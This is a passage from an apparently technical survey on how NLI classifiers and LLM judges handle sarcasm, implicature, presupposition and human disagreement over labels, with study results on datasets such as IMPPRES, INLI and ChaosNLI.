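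The labels in the Reddit test come from the commenters, who mark their sarcasm with "/s", and half the comments are sarcastic. Five people who judged the comments were right 83% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 85% of the time. GPT-4 was right 70% of the time, less often than a simple program that looks at pairs of neighboring words, which scored 77%. Llama 2 13B, trained on Reddit comments, matched the average person.

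GPT-4 mostly erred by labeling sincere comments as sarcastic. Its accuracy of 70% and F1 score of 0.75 mean that it caught about 90% of the sarcastic comments but also flagged about half of the sincere ones. Llama 2 13B without fine-tuning called nearly every comment sarcastic.

Swapping the labels of comments flagged as sarcastic can therefore add more errors than it removes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are sarcastic, and the classifier labels all 1,000 correctly according to their literal reading. Without swapping, 100 labels are wrong about what the author meant. A detector with GPT-4's error rates would flag 90 of the sarcastic comments and 450 of the sincere ones, so swapping the flagged labels would correct 90 and make 450 others wrong, leaving 460 wrong in total. GPT-4 is an old model, but the calculation applies to any detector that often mistakes sincere comments for sarcasm. It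 is safer to have a person read the flagged comments.

### Comparing the words with the situation

Inoshita and Mizuno tried to improve detection by splitting it into steps. One LLM call rates how positive the words are on a scale from −1 to 1. A second imagines the situation in which somebody might have written them, and a third rates how people would normally feel about that situation. The program then subtracts the ratings:

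$$D = M_{\text{literal}} - E_{\text{norm}}$$

For the remark about the neighbors, the words might score 0.8 and the situation −0.7, so the gap $D$ is 1.5. A large gap is a sign of sarcasm, but exaggeration, jokes and lies can produce one too. A fourth call therefore estimates the probability that the author meant to be sarcastic, and a small statistical model trained on labelled examples combines the results.

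With GPT-4.1-mini, this method averaged 75.0% over the three datasets, compared with 73.1% for asking the same model directly and 71.8% for BERT. Removing the estimate of the author's intention hurt accuracy the most. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 hardly changed accuracy. Three other prompting methods, which make the model reason about contradictions and other cues, did slightly worse on average than asking directly.

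In this method, the LLM has to guess the situation from the post alone. The guess may be good enough for a remark like "Driving in Detroit is fun". But if a post praises a speech that the LLM knows nothing about, the LLM may imagine a situation as positive as the words, leaving no gap between the two.

### What more context adds

Supplying the actual context can help where guessing fails, but it can also mislead the model. *MuSaG* (2025), a collection of sarcastic and sincere statements in German, includes a sarcastic remark that this is exactly how to win people's hearts. Without context, the model labelled it sincere whether it received the text, the sound or the video, and adding the preceding conversation corrected the mistake. In another case, the model correctly labelled a sincere explanation of how parliament would review a draft law, but got it wrong when the conversation was added.

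Speakers also signal sarcasm with tone of voice, which text leaves out. *MuVaC* (2026) found that LLMs without special training did poorly at detecting sarcasm in dialogues, and suggests that missing sound is the reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *SarcasmReasoner* that weren't trained on the task received the sound and still did worse than the support vector machine. Training on the task raised one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from an F1 score of 0.55 to 0.72, slightly ahead of the support vector machine's 0.70. So the models may be unable to use tone until they are trained on labelled examples.

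Signs of sarcasm also differ between communities. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that Nigerian speakers can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, which the usual English benchmarks miss. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that models trained on English from countries where it is the main native language do worse on other varieties, especially for sarcasm. It also concludes that making models larger isn't enough to make them understand sarcasm. A developer should therefore test a detector on text from the people whose posts it will analyse.

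### How well LLMs interpret an ironic remark

An LLM judge that labels a pair by its intended meaning has to work out what the author meant, not just that the remark is sarcastic. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested this with 125 multiple-choice questions about irony in short stories. In one story, two children are fighting in the back of a car on a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. One wrong answer is the literal reading, that he enjoys the fighting.

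The models answered directly, after reasoning step by step, or after reading a summary of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and clear. When the literal meaning doesn't fit that assumption, they look for an implicature, something the speaker suggests without saying it.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | With Grice's theory |
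|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 66% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 74% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 44% | 55% |

The summary of Grice's theory helped every model and brought GPT-4o up to the human level. Step-by-step reasoning alone helped four models and hurt two. Some of the gain from the summary may come from the hint that a remark can have a hidden meaning. On the full set of 520 questions, which also covers metaphors, lies and indirect requests, GPT-4o scored 88% with step-by-step reasoning and 94% with Grice's theory. It still scored 90% when the prompt named an invented theory without explaining it.

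These scores are weak evidence of how well models understand sincere remarks, because Sato and colleagues chose only questions about non-literal meaning. A model that always looks for a hidden meaning could do well on their test and then misread a father who really is enjoying the drive. *(RSA)^2* (2025) provides a way to check for this by taking 50 stories with an ironic remark and rewriting each one so that the speaker means the remark literally. Only the situation differs between the two versions, so a model must use it to decide which meaning is intended. The paper also reports that LLMs tend to favor literal interpretations and those that repeat words from the remark.

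*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also reports models labelling sincere or playful talk as sarcastic. The study gave five LLMs 690 remarks from television shows, along with the preceding dialogue, to sort into seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan or polite, or "not sarcasm". In one scene, a man jokingly calls his friend a "big liar", and every model labelled the remark as obnoxious sarcasm, although it isn't sarcastic.

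The best accuracy was 57.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, but always answering "not sarcasm" would score about 50% because about half of the remarks are not sarcastic. Claude recognized 91% of the sincere remarks but gave the right type for at most a third of the remarks in any sarcastic category. Prompting it to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation improved its accuracy on most types but lowered its accuracy on sincere remarks to 66%. That loss matters for a tool that only has to decide whether to read a remark literally, while confusing deadpan with polite sarcasm does not.

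### Naming the speaker's emotion

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Seven LLMs were given a few sentences of context and the relationship between speaker and listener, and had to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. On the 60 sarcastic remarks, they were right 15.2% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both scored 11.7%.

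Chun and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs miss the cues people use to understand sarcasm. But the test also requires choosing the right emotion. In one scene, a programmer has accidentally undone most of the team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness. A model that answered "anger" would be marked wrong, even if it had recognized that the teammate wasn't praising anyone. The same model could still correctly label the NLI hypothesis "The teammate is unhappy with how things went."

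People often disagreed on these questions too. Agreement among the annotators on sarcastic remarks was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were all undergraduates at one college, and the researchers wrote the scenes. The test is therefore good evidence that LLMs choose different emotion words from these students, but weak evidence that they take sarcastic remarks literally.

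People often disagree about whether a post is ironic. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on 66% of the 2,989 Twitter and Reddit posts in the EPIC collection. An LLM judge that must choose between two labels for such a post hides that uncertainty. If the prompt asks for the author's opinion and allows "unclear" as an answer, the tool can set these posts aside for a person to read with the rest of the conversation.

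## What a sentence implies without stating

Sincere speakers also convey more than they literally state. Someone who says "Some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did, because listeners assume that a speaker who knew everyone had left would have said "all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" belong to a scale on which "all" is the stronger word. The speaker can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting herself: "Some of the guests left. In fact, all of them did."

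"She stopped smoking" presupposes, or takes for granted, that she used to smoke. Presuppositions usually remain when a sentence is negated or turned into a question, so "She didn't stop smoking" and "Did she stop smoking?" both still suggest that she smoked.

A strict reader chooses entailment only if the hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premise is true. An ordinary reader also counts what the speaker suggests or takes for granted. The two readers therefore label some pairs differently:

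| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict reader | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of the guests left" | "Not all of the guests left" | Neutral | Entailment |
| "Some of the guests left" | "All of the guests left" | Neutral | Contradiction |
| "She stopped smoking" | "She used to smoke" | Entailment | Entailment |
| "She didn't stop smoking" | "She used to smoke" | Neutral | Entailment |

In the last row, the strict reader reasons that a woman who never smoked didn't stop smoking. Linguists disagree about this case, since some count presuppositions as part of a sentence's literal meaning.

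### Which inferences BERT made

In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) built a test set called IMPPRES to find out which kind of reader NLI models resemble. Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The sentences are grammatical but sometimes odd, as in "Sabrina only reveals this pasta." The test set has about 25,500 pairs according to one version of the paper and 32,000 according to another.

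Each pair that tests an implicature has two labels, a logical one based on the literal meaning and a pragmatic one based on what an ordinary reader would infer. For "some" and "not all", the logical label is neutral and the pragmatic label is entailment. Pairs that test presuppositions have only a pragmatic label. Control pairs, such as "all" with "none", check that a model understands the words.

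Jeretič and colleagues tested three models trained on MNLI, and only BERT-large passed all the implicature controls. On the pairs with "some" and "all", it gave the pragmatic label 55% of the time, the logical label 36% and neither 9%. It gave the pragmatic label more often when "some" was in the premise and less often when the pair contained a negation. A tool that uses such a classifier therefore can't rely on it to apply either the pragmatic or the logical reading consistently.

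On the other scales, BERT didn't draw implicatures. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and likewise pairs like "good" and "excellent". Its answers on "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels, and its answers on numbers followed no consistent reading.

It did better on some presuppositions:

| Premise | Presupposition | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Only Lucille went to Spain" | "Lucille went to Spain" | Always entailment |
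| "Bill's handyman won" | "Bill has a handyman" | Always entailment |
| "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" | "Someone disliked Veronica" | Always entailment |
| "Both flowers that bloomed died" | "Exactly two flowers bloomed" | Almost never entailment |

Jeretič and colleagues suspect that the word "exactly" explains part of the failure in the last row, because MNLI's writers may have used it mostly in neutral hypotheses. BERT also had trouble with verbs that describe a change, such as "stopped" in "stopped smoking".

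BERT still accepted a presupposition at least 80% of the time after the premise became a question, a negation or an "if" clause. This figure covers only cases where it accepted the presupposition of the plain sentence and also correctly treated ordinary entailments as cancelled by a question or a negation. But it didn't reliably choose neutral when the premise was "Did Jo's cat go?" and the hypothesis was "Amy has a cat". It may have matched the cat regardless of the owner. A model that ignores word order also did well, so accepting a presupposition doesn't take much understanding of the sentence.

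BERT can't have learned much about presupposition or implicature from MNLI. Three experts examined 200 MNLI pairs, and at least two agreed on a presupposition in only eight pairs and on an implicature in only three. BERT probably learned what it did about them from the ordinary text it was trained on before NLI training.

### Presuppositions after "if"

Presuppositions are less predictable in conditional sentences. "If George has a dog, I wonder how loud George's dog barks" doesn't imply that George has a dog. But "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport" does imply that John has a sister.

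*Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on presuppositions in conditionals, using 18,000 sentence pairs built from 3,600 conditional sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from linguists' templates. RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI struggled, as did GPT-4o and three other LLMs. Further training on IMPPRES or a similar dataset often made the classifiers worse on conditionals. Linguists have no complete theory of when a conditional keeps the presuppositions of its clauses, so some labels rest on judgement. Two annotators agreed on 99.86% of the pairs they both labelled, but the templates may have made the intended answer easy to recognise.

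### Implied entailments outside the templates

Most implications don't depend on a particular word. Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." Her answer doesn't mention the party, but Diane will understand that Sophie doesn't want to go.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, use this exchange in INLI, a dataset of 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each:

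| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Explicit entailment | "Sophie claims to be too tired." |
| Implied entailment | "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening." |
| Contradiction | "Sophie is excited to attend the party this evening." |
| Neutral | "The party will take place outside." |

An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar of the premise. An implied entailment requires a further step, such as drawing on knowledge of the world or of how people talk. Havaldar and colleagues built the pairs from examples in four existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. They used the LLM Gemini-Pro to turn each example into a premise and an implied entailment, then to edit that entailment into the other three hypotheses.

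They trained copies of the language model T5-XXL on four standard NLI datasets and tested how often each copy recognised INLI's entailments. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool NLI models, and WANLI contains pairs that an LLM wrote and people revised. The second column gives another trained model's estimate of the share of each dataset's own entailments that are implied.

| Training data | Share of implied entailments | Accuracy on explicit entailments | Accuracy on implied entailments |
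|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 3.7% | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 98.3% | 71.4% |

The gap is 38 to 44 points for the first three datasets and 27 for ANLI. Havaldar and colleagues compare scores near 50% to random guessing, but guessing among three labels would give 33%. The models recognised about half of the implied entailments, so a summary checker that relied on them would treat the other half as unsupported claims.

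Training on INLI corrected much of this. With both kinds of entailment merged into one label, T5-XXL's accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%, while its accuracy on the standard datasets fell by at most 1.3 points. The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of text. A model trained on INLI's conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on descriptions of social situations.

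INLI's hypotheses also contain clues to their labels. A model given only the hypothesis scored 59.5%, while guessing among four equally common labels would score 25%. Havaldar and colleagues consider this comparable with other datasets, but those have only three labels. Some of the labels are also debatable. When Teresa asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, Alicia answers that she "could do with a stiff drink", and the hypothesis that she hopes to spend time with Teresa is labelled as implied. In a check of 200 pairs, the majority of three annotators agreed with 93.5% of the labels, but all three were among the paper's six authors.

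In August 2024, with eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o labelled 60.8% of the implied entailments correctly, GPT-4 labelled 64.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet 73.8%. The fine-tuned T5-XXL scored 88.5%. The LLMs' scores understate how many of these entailments they detected, because labelling an implied entailment as explicit also counted as an error.

### Implications in real conversations

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 271 implicatures. Each model had to label the implied statement true or false. The table gives the share of implicatures that people and the best model each recognised.

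| Source of the implicature | Number | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 46 | 100% | Gemma 3 27B: 100% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 31 | 90% | Llama 3.3 70B: 94% |
| Short dialogues from earlier datasets | 144 | 91% | GPT-5.4 with reasoning: 81% |
| Other remarks in telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | Llama 3.3 70B: 60% |

The perfect score on "some" is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100% when the prompt left out the conversation and asked only about the implied statement. One such statement is that not all places "nail them for tax", and "not all" is a safe guess about almost anything.

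The last row is closest to the text an analysis tool would process. In one conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family golfs near home. But a model that answers "false" may just be applying the strict standard, since the prompt didn't offer "neutral". People were scored differently. They rated how likely each statement was, and counted as recognising an implicature if their average rating was above their usual level.

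Speakers can cancel an implicature in their next sentence, as the golfer's family does by adding that the house is taking up their time. For the telephone remarks, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted how often a model both recognised the implicature and then lowered its probability after the cancellation. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did so in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. Splitting a document into single sentences makes this harder, because the classifier may not receive the cancellation together with the remark it cancels.

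LLMs can also be stricter than ordinary readers. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 extracted statements from short texts and decided which ones the text supports. For descriptions of social situations, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements, while human readers rejected 7%. For shorter, more factual texts, the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study used only 15 texts of each kind, with different groups of readers for each. The prompt may also have encouraged strictness, since it includes an example in which being classmates for five years doesn't imply friendship.

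### The case for recording only what the text states

*When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) argues that only a claim can entail or contradict anything, because only a claim can be true or false. A person who asks "Did Loral harm national security?" hasn't claimed that it did. Yet MNLI labels this question and "National security was not in danger" a contradiction. It gives the same label to the phrases "The kids." and "The adults."

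In a sample of 1,000 MNLI premises, Gubelmann and colleagues found 153 questions, commands and fragments that make no claim. They estimate that about 10% of MNLI's pairs therefore have the wrong label. On 1,218 such pairs, where the strict answer is always neutral, three classifiers trained on MNLI averaged 32% accuracy. Further training raised RoBERTa-large to 89%, but average accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from about 87% to 77%. Gubelmann and colleagues attribute most of that loss to wrong labels in MNLI itself. Another likely cause is that every neutral example in the training set that worked best had a premise the sorting program had marked as a question, command or fragment. A model could learn from this that plain statements are never neutral.

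This standard conflicts with IMPPRES, which labels "Did Jo's cat go?" as entailing that Jo has a cat. Gubelmann and colleagues accept that questions have presuppositions but don't count them as entailments.

### The case for recording what readers infer

The ordinary standard, what a typical reader would infer, goes back to the RTE contest. Within a year, linguists were arguing over whether it could be defined precisely. Jeretič and colleagues think this looser definition won largely because untrained annotators can apply it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the result "entailment by democracy" and considers it reasonable for studying everyday language use.

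The instructions for SNLI and MNLI don't settle the matter. SNLI's writers had to produce a caption that was "definitely" true, and the definition for MNLI is "necessarily true or appropriate". Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, express one reading of these words in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

$$E(a,b) \iff \Diamond a \land \Box(a \rightarrow b)$$

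The premise $a$ entails the hypothesis $b$ if $a$ is true in at least one possible situation ($\Diamond$) and $b$ is true in every possible situation ($\Box$) where $a$ is true. Because annotators may use their knowledge of the world, Blanck and colleagues suggest counting only situations similar enough to the real one.

Much of the dispute is about which situations are similar enough to consider. A strict reader of "Some of the guests left" includes the situation in which all of them left, but an ordinary reader excludes it, because people who know that everyone left rarely say "some".

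### Matching the standard to the task

Checking quotations calls for the strict standard. If Sophie said she was too tired, a newspaper can't report that she said she didn't want to go to the party. Gubelmann and colleagues mention feedback on students' arguments and court testimony, where software that extracts claims must not turn a lawyer's question into a statement.

A classifier that reads opinions should use the ordinary standard. A tenant who writes "I have started sleeping with earplugs" does not say that the noise is a problem, so a strict classifier would label "The tenant is bothered by the noise" neutral, and the housing company would miss the complaint. Havaldar and colleagues make the same argument about mental health, where people often express feelings indirectly.

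Comparing documents is harder, because an implicature depends on what the speaker knows. If one inspector reports that some of the pipes leak and another reports that all of them do, both reports can be true, because the first inspector may have checked only a few pipes. An ordinary reader may wrongly see a contradiction, which the strict label, neutral, avoids.

Summary checking needs both standards, since a fair summary may say that Sophie turned down the invitation but shouldn't claim that she said so. A classifier with INLI's four labels can accept the first claim and flag the second. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) uses INLI to train a model that represents each sentence twice, once for its explicit meaning and once for its implied meaning. The simplest way to get an LLM judge to make the distinction is to ask for it in the prompt, with an example of a stated and an implied conclusion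 from the kind of text the judge will read.

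## Pairs on which human readers disagree

Strict and ordinary readers label some pairs differently because they apply different standards, but people who follow the same instructions disagree too. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis says that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". When 100 crowd workers labelled this pair, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so whichever of the two labels a dataset records, half of these workers chose the other.

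Datasets record a single label for each pair, usually the majority choice of five people. That works if each pair has one right answer and the votes against it are mistakes. If readers interpret the sentences differently, a single label loses that information, and the dataset should keep the share of readers who choose each label (the label distribution).

### Slips or different readings

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and asked 50 crowd workers per pair to rate on a sliding bar how likely the hypothesis was. After they removed unreliable workers, 496 pairs remained, with 39 ratings each on average.

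If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs a second group made up more than a fifth of the readers. For example, readers split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and over whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true.

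Giving readers more context, so that they have less of the situation to imagine, may not reduce their disagreement. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave readers single words, then sentences, then whole paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Readers of the single words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. With a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group chose contradiction and a smaller group chose neutral. Reader fatigue from the longer texts could explain part of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory.

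### One hundred labels for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they set an entry test of five easy questions, which about 40% failed, and mixed more easy pairs into the work to catch people who stopped paying attention.

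Among the contested pairs that Nie and colleagues relabeled, the new majority differed from the original label in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These changes affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, although some labels would probably also change among the pairs they did not relabel.

| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis | Original five labels | 100 new labels |
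|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | "A woman is listening to music." | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols | "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols." | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
| Men having a drink find a blonde with a fabulous figure at the bar | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |

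For the headphones and the pistols, nearly all the new readers agree, and the original label looks like a plain mistake. For the men at the bar, the majority label stayed the same, but it is weak evidence of which label most readers would choose. If 60% of all readers favour one label and 40% another, most of a random group of five will choose the less popular label about 32% of the time.

### Accuracy falls as readers split

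To measure how contested a pair is, Nie and colleagues used the entropy of its label distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of readers who chose label $l$. The entropy is 0 if all readers agree and about 1.58 if they split equally among the three labels. It is 0.37 for the pair about the woman with the headphones and 1 for the pair about the parachute.

Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and several similar models on SNLI and MNLI together, then grouped the ChaosNLI pairs by how much human readers disagreed on the label, measured by entropy. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the least disagreement to about 50% on those with the most, where some models did worse than a program that always gives the same label.

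Low scores on such pairs are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score. Nie and colleagues therefore had a separate group label 200 pairs from each dataset, again with 100 labels per pair, and took the majority label for each pair.

| Labeller | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new majority | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
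| Second group of readers | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

RoBERTa scores as well as 100 people when judged against MNLI's original labels, but more than 20 points below them when judged against the new majority label. The original labels for these pairs are so unreliable that they hide this gap.

The classifiers' probabilities also poorly matched how readers divided. Nie and colleagues compared distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. On MNLI, the two groups of readers were 0.07 apart. The closest model was 0.31 from the readers, about the same as a program that gives each label a probability of one third. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a similar mismatch in BERT, which sometimes gave one label a high probability on pairs that divided readers and spread its probability across labels on pairs they agreed on. A contradiction probability of 0.87 therefore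 doesn't mean that 87% of readers would choose contradiction.

### Large language models on the contested pairs

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were Mistral models. The five benchmarks were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the hardest part of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

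The models needed solved examples in the prompt on every benchmark except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, and more than three or four added little. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so the low scores without examples may partly reflect confusion about the format. The best models scored 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models themselves and looked for test pairs that had leaked into the training data. They found no sign that leaks had raised the scores.

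They then read 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The model labelled the pair neutral, as did 31 of the 100 ChaosNLI readers, while the other 69 chose contradiction. The model labelled another pair entailment and 66 readers agreed, but the original label is neutral. The scoring can also favour the model, which got credit for choosing contradiction on a pair where 48 readers chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction.

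The "40 out of 40" result is weaker evidence than it seems. The printed examples come from ChaosNLI, which contains only pairs on which the original labellers had disagreed, and anyone who looks for ambiguity in a model's mistakes will often find some. In a stricter test from the same study, Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels with ChaosNLI's new majority labels. The largest model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MNLI pairs and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI pairs. If bad labels explained most of its errors, its accuracy should have come much closer to the second group of readers' 86% and 94%.

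The LLMs' probabilities matched the readers better than BERT's had, and larger models matched them better than smaller ones. But all the models still differed from the readers much more than one group of readers differs from another.

Reasoning before answering doesn't close the gap. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. Reasoning raised accuracy on the SNLI pairs for all seven but lowered it on the MNLI pairs for five, leaving them all between 61% and 69%. Chen and colleagues also gave each model reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the readers, with the rest depending mostly on which model was answering. The reasoning text therefore largely determined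 which label a model ranked first, but had little effect on how well the model estimated the share of readers who would choose another.

Taking a majority vote among several LLMs has limits too. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the judges agreed with the human label on an average of 66.0% of MNLI pairs and 81.2% of SNLI pairs. Their majority vote scored 68.6% and 86.5%, while the best single judge scored 72.0% and 85.3%. On 38 MNLI pairs, all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. If their errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such pairs. These pairs may be unusually hard, or the judges may share a weakness. In either case, 32 matching answers are weaker evidence than 32 independent ones would be.

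### Telling a mistake from a second reading

A vote count can't show whether someone who chose an unpopular label misread the sentence or had a good reason. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked four annotators with training in computational linguistics to label 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and justify each label with a sentence. Annotators could give a pair more than one label.

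At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each justification, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as a mistake if no one who chose it still accepted their own justification for it.

In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose entailment, two chose neutral and one chose contradiction. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasons, so only neutral remained.

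The annotators gave the 500 pairs an average of 1.76 different labels each, 878 in all. On a second look, they withdrew 129 of these, about 15%, which left an average of 1.50 per pair. So some of the disagreement came from mistakes, but most of it remained.

The method depends on annotators judging their own work fairly. In the newspaper pair, two colleagues still accepted the reason for contradiction after its author had abandoned it. Annotators may also give in to the group after reading three other justifications, or stubbornly defend their own mistakes.

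Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find mistakes by looking at how popular each label was. Of the 100 labels with the least support among ChaosNLI's crowd workers, 35 were mistakes, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Unpopular labels were more likely than average to be mistakes, but most were defensible. GPT-4 could read the justifications, and 46 of the 100 labels it ranked most likely to be mistakes were mistakes. The researchers found about as many using the judgments of the annotators' colleagues.

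The justifications also show that people can agree about a sentence and still label it differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which two annotators both relied on the premise not mentioning something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. Annotators also had personal leanings, with neutral making up 44% of one annotator's labels and nearly 60% of another's on the same VariErr pairs.

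*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) repeated the VariErr procedure with four Llama and Qwen models in place of people. Three of the models justified all three labels for every pair. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own justifications an average rating of 0.85 out of 1 when it rated them one at a time, but 0.65 when it rated them side by side. Dropping the low-rated justifications brought the labels closer to ChaosNLI's distributions. A plausible justification from an LLM judge is therefore weak support for its label, since the same model could probably have justified the other two.

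### How much sentence structure contributes

NLI models make mistakes on words such as "not", "every" and "most", and human readers might disagree over them too. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find such words in ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs.

Readers disagreed somewhat more about hypotheses with words that reverse or block the usual direction of entailment. A randomly chosen hypothesis with such a word has higher entropy than a randomly chosen one without about 64% of the time. Even this difference is uncertain, because the program sometimes misidentifies words, and some kinds of error could shrink the difference to almost nothing.

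Structure explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in entropy across individual pairs. A model that used it to predict whether a pair was more contested than average had an AUROC of 61%, not far above guessing. One pair that divided readers has none of these words. Its premise says that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and its hypothesis says that some are very unhelpful. Readers chose entailment 25 times, neutral 49 times and contradiction 26 times.

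ChaosNLI leaves out the pairs on which the original labellers agreed, so sentence structure may matter more or less in a full dataset. The program also ignores "if" clauses. With those caveats, a developer can't use a search for negation to find the pairs that readers disagree on.

### Clear and ambiguous texts

The link between human disagreement and model errors also appears outside NLI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) relabelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same yes/no question about each text, such as whether it concerns gun control.

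With one coder's answers set aside, a text counted as clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the LLMs matched the coder set aside on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. Human coders would do no better on the ambiguous texts. When two coders give opposite answers to a yes/no question, the third agrees with exactly one of them, so their agreement with the third must average 50%.

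Nakamura and colleagues reduced disagreement on one task by adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent LLMs came close to 0.64, but two older 7-billion-parameter models did worse with the longer instructions.

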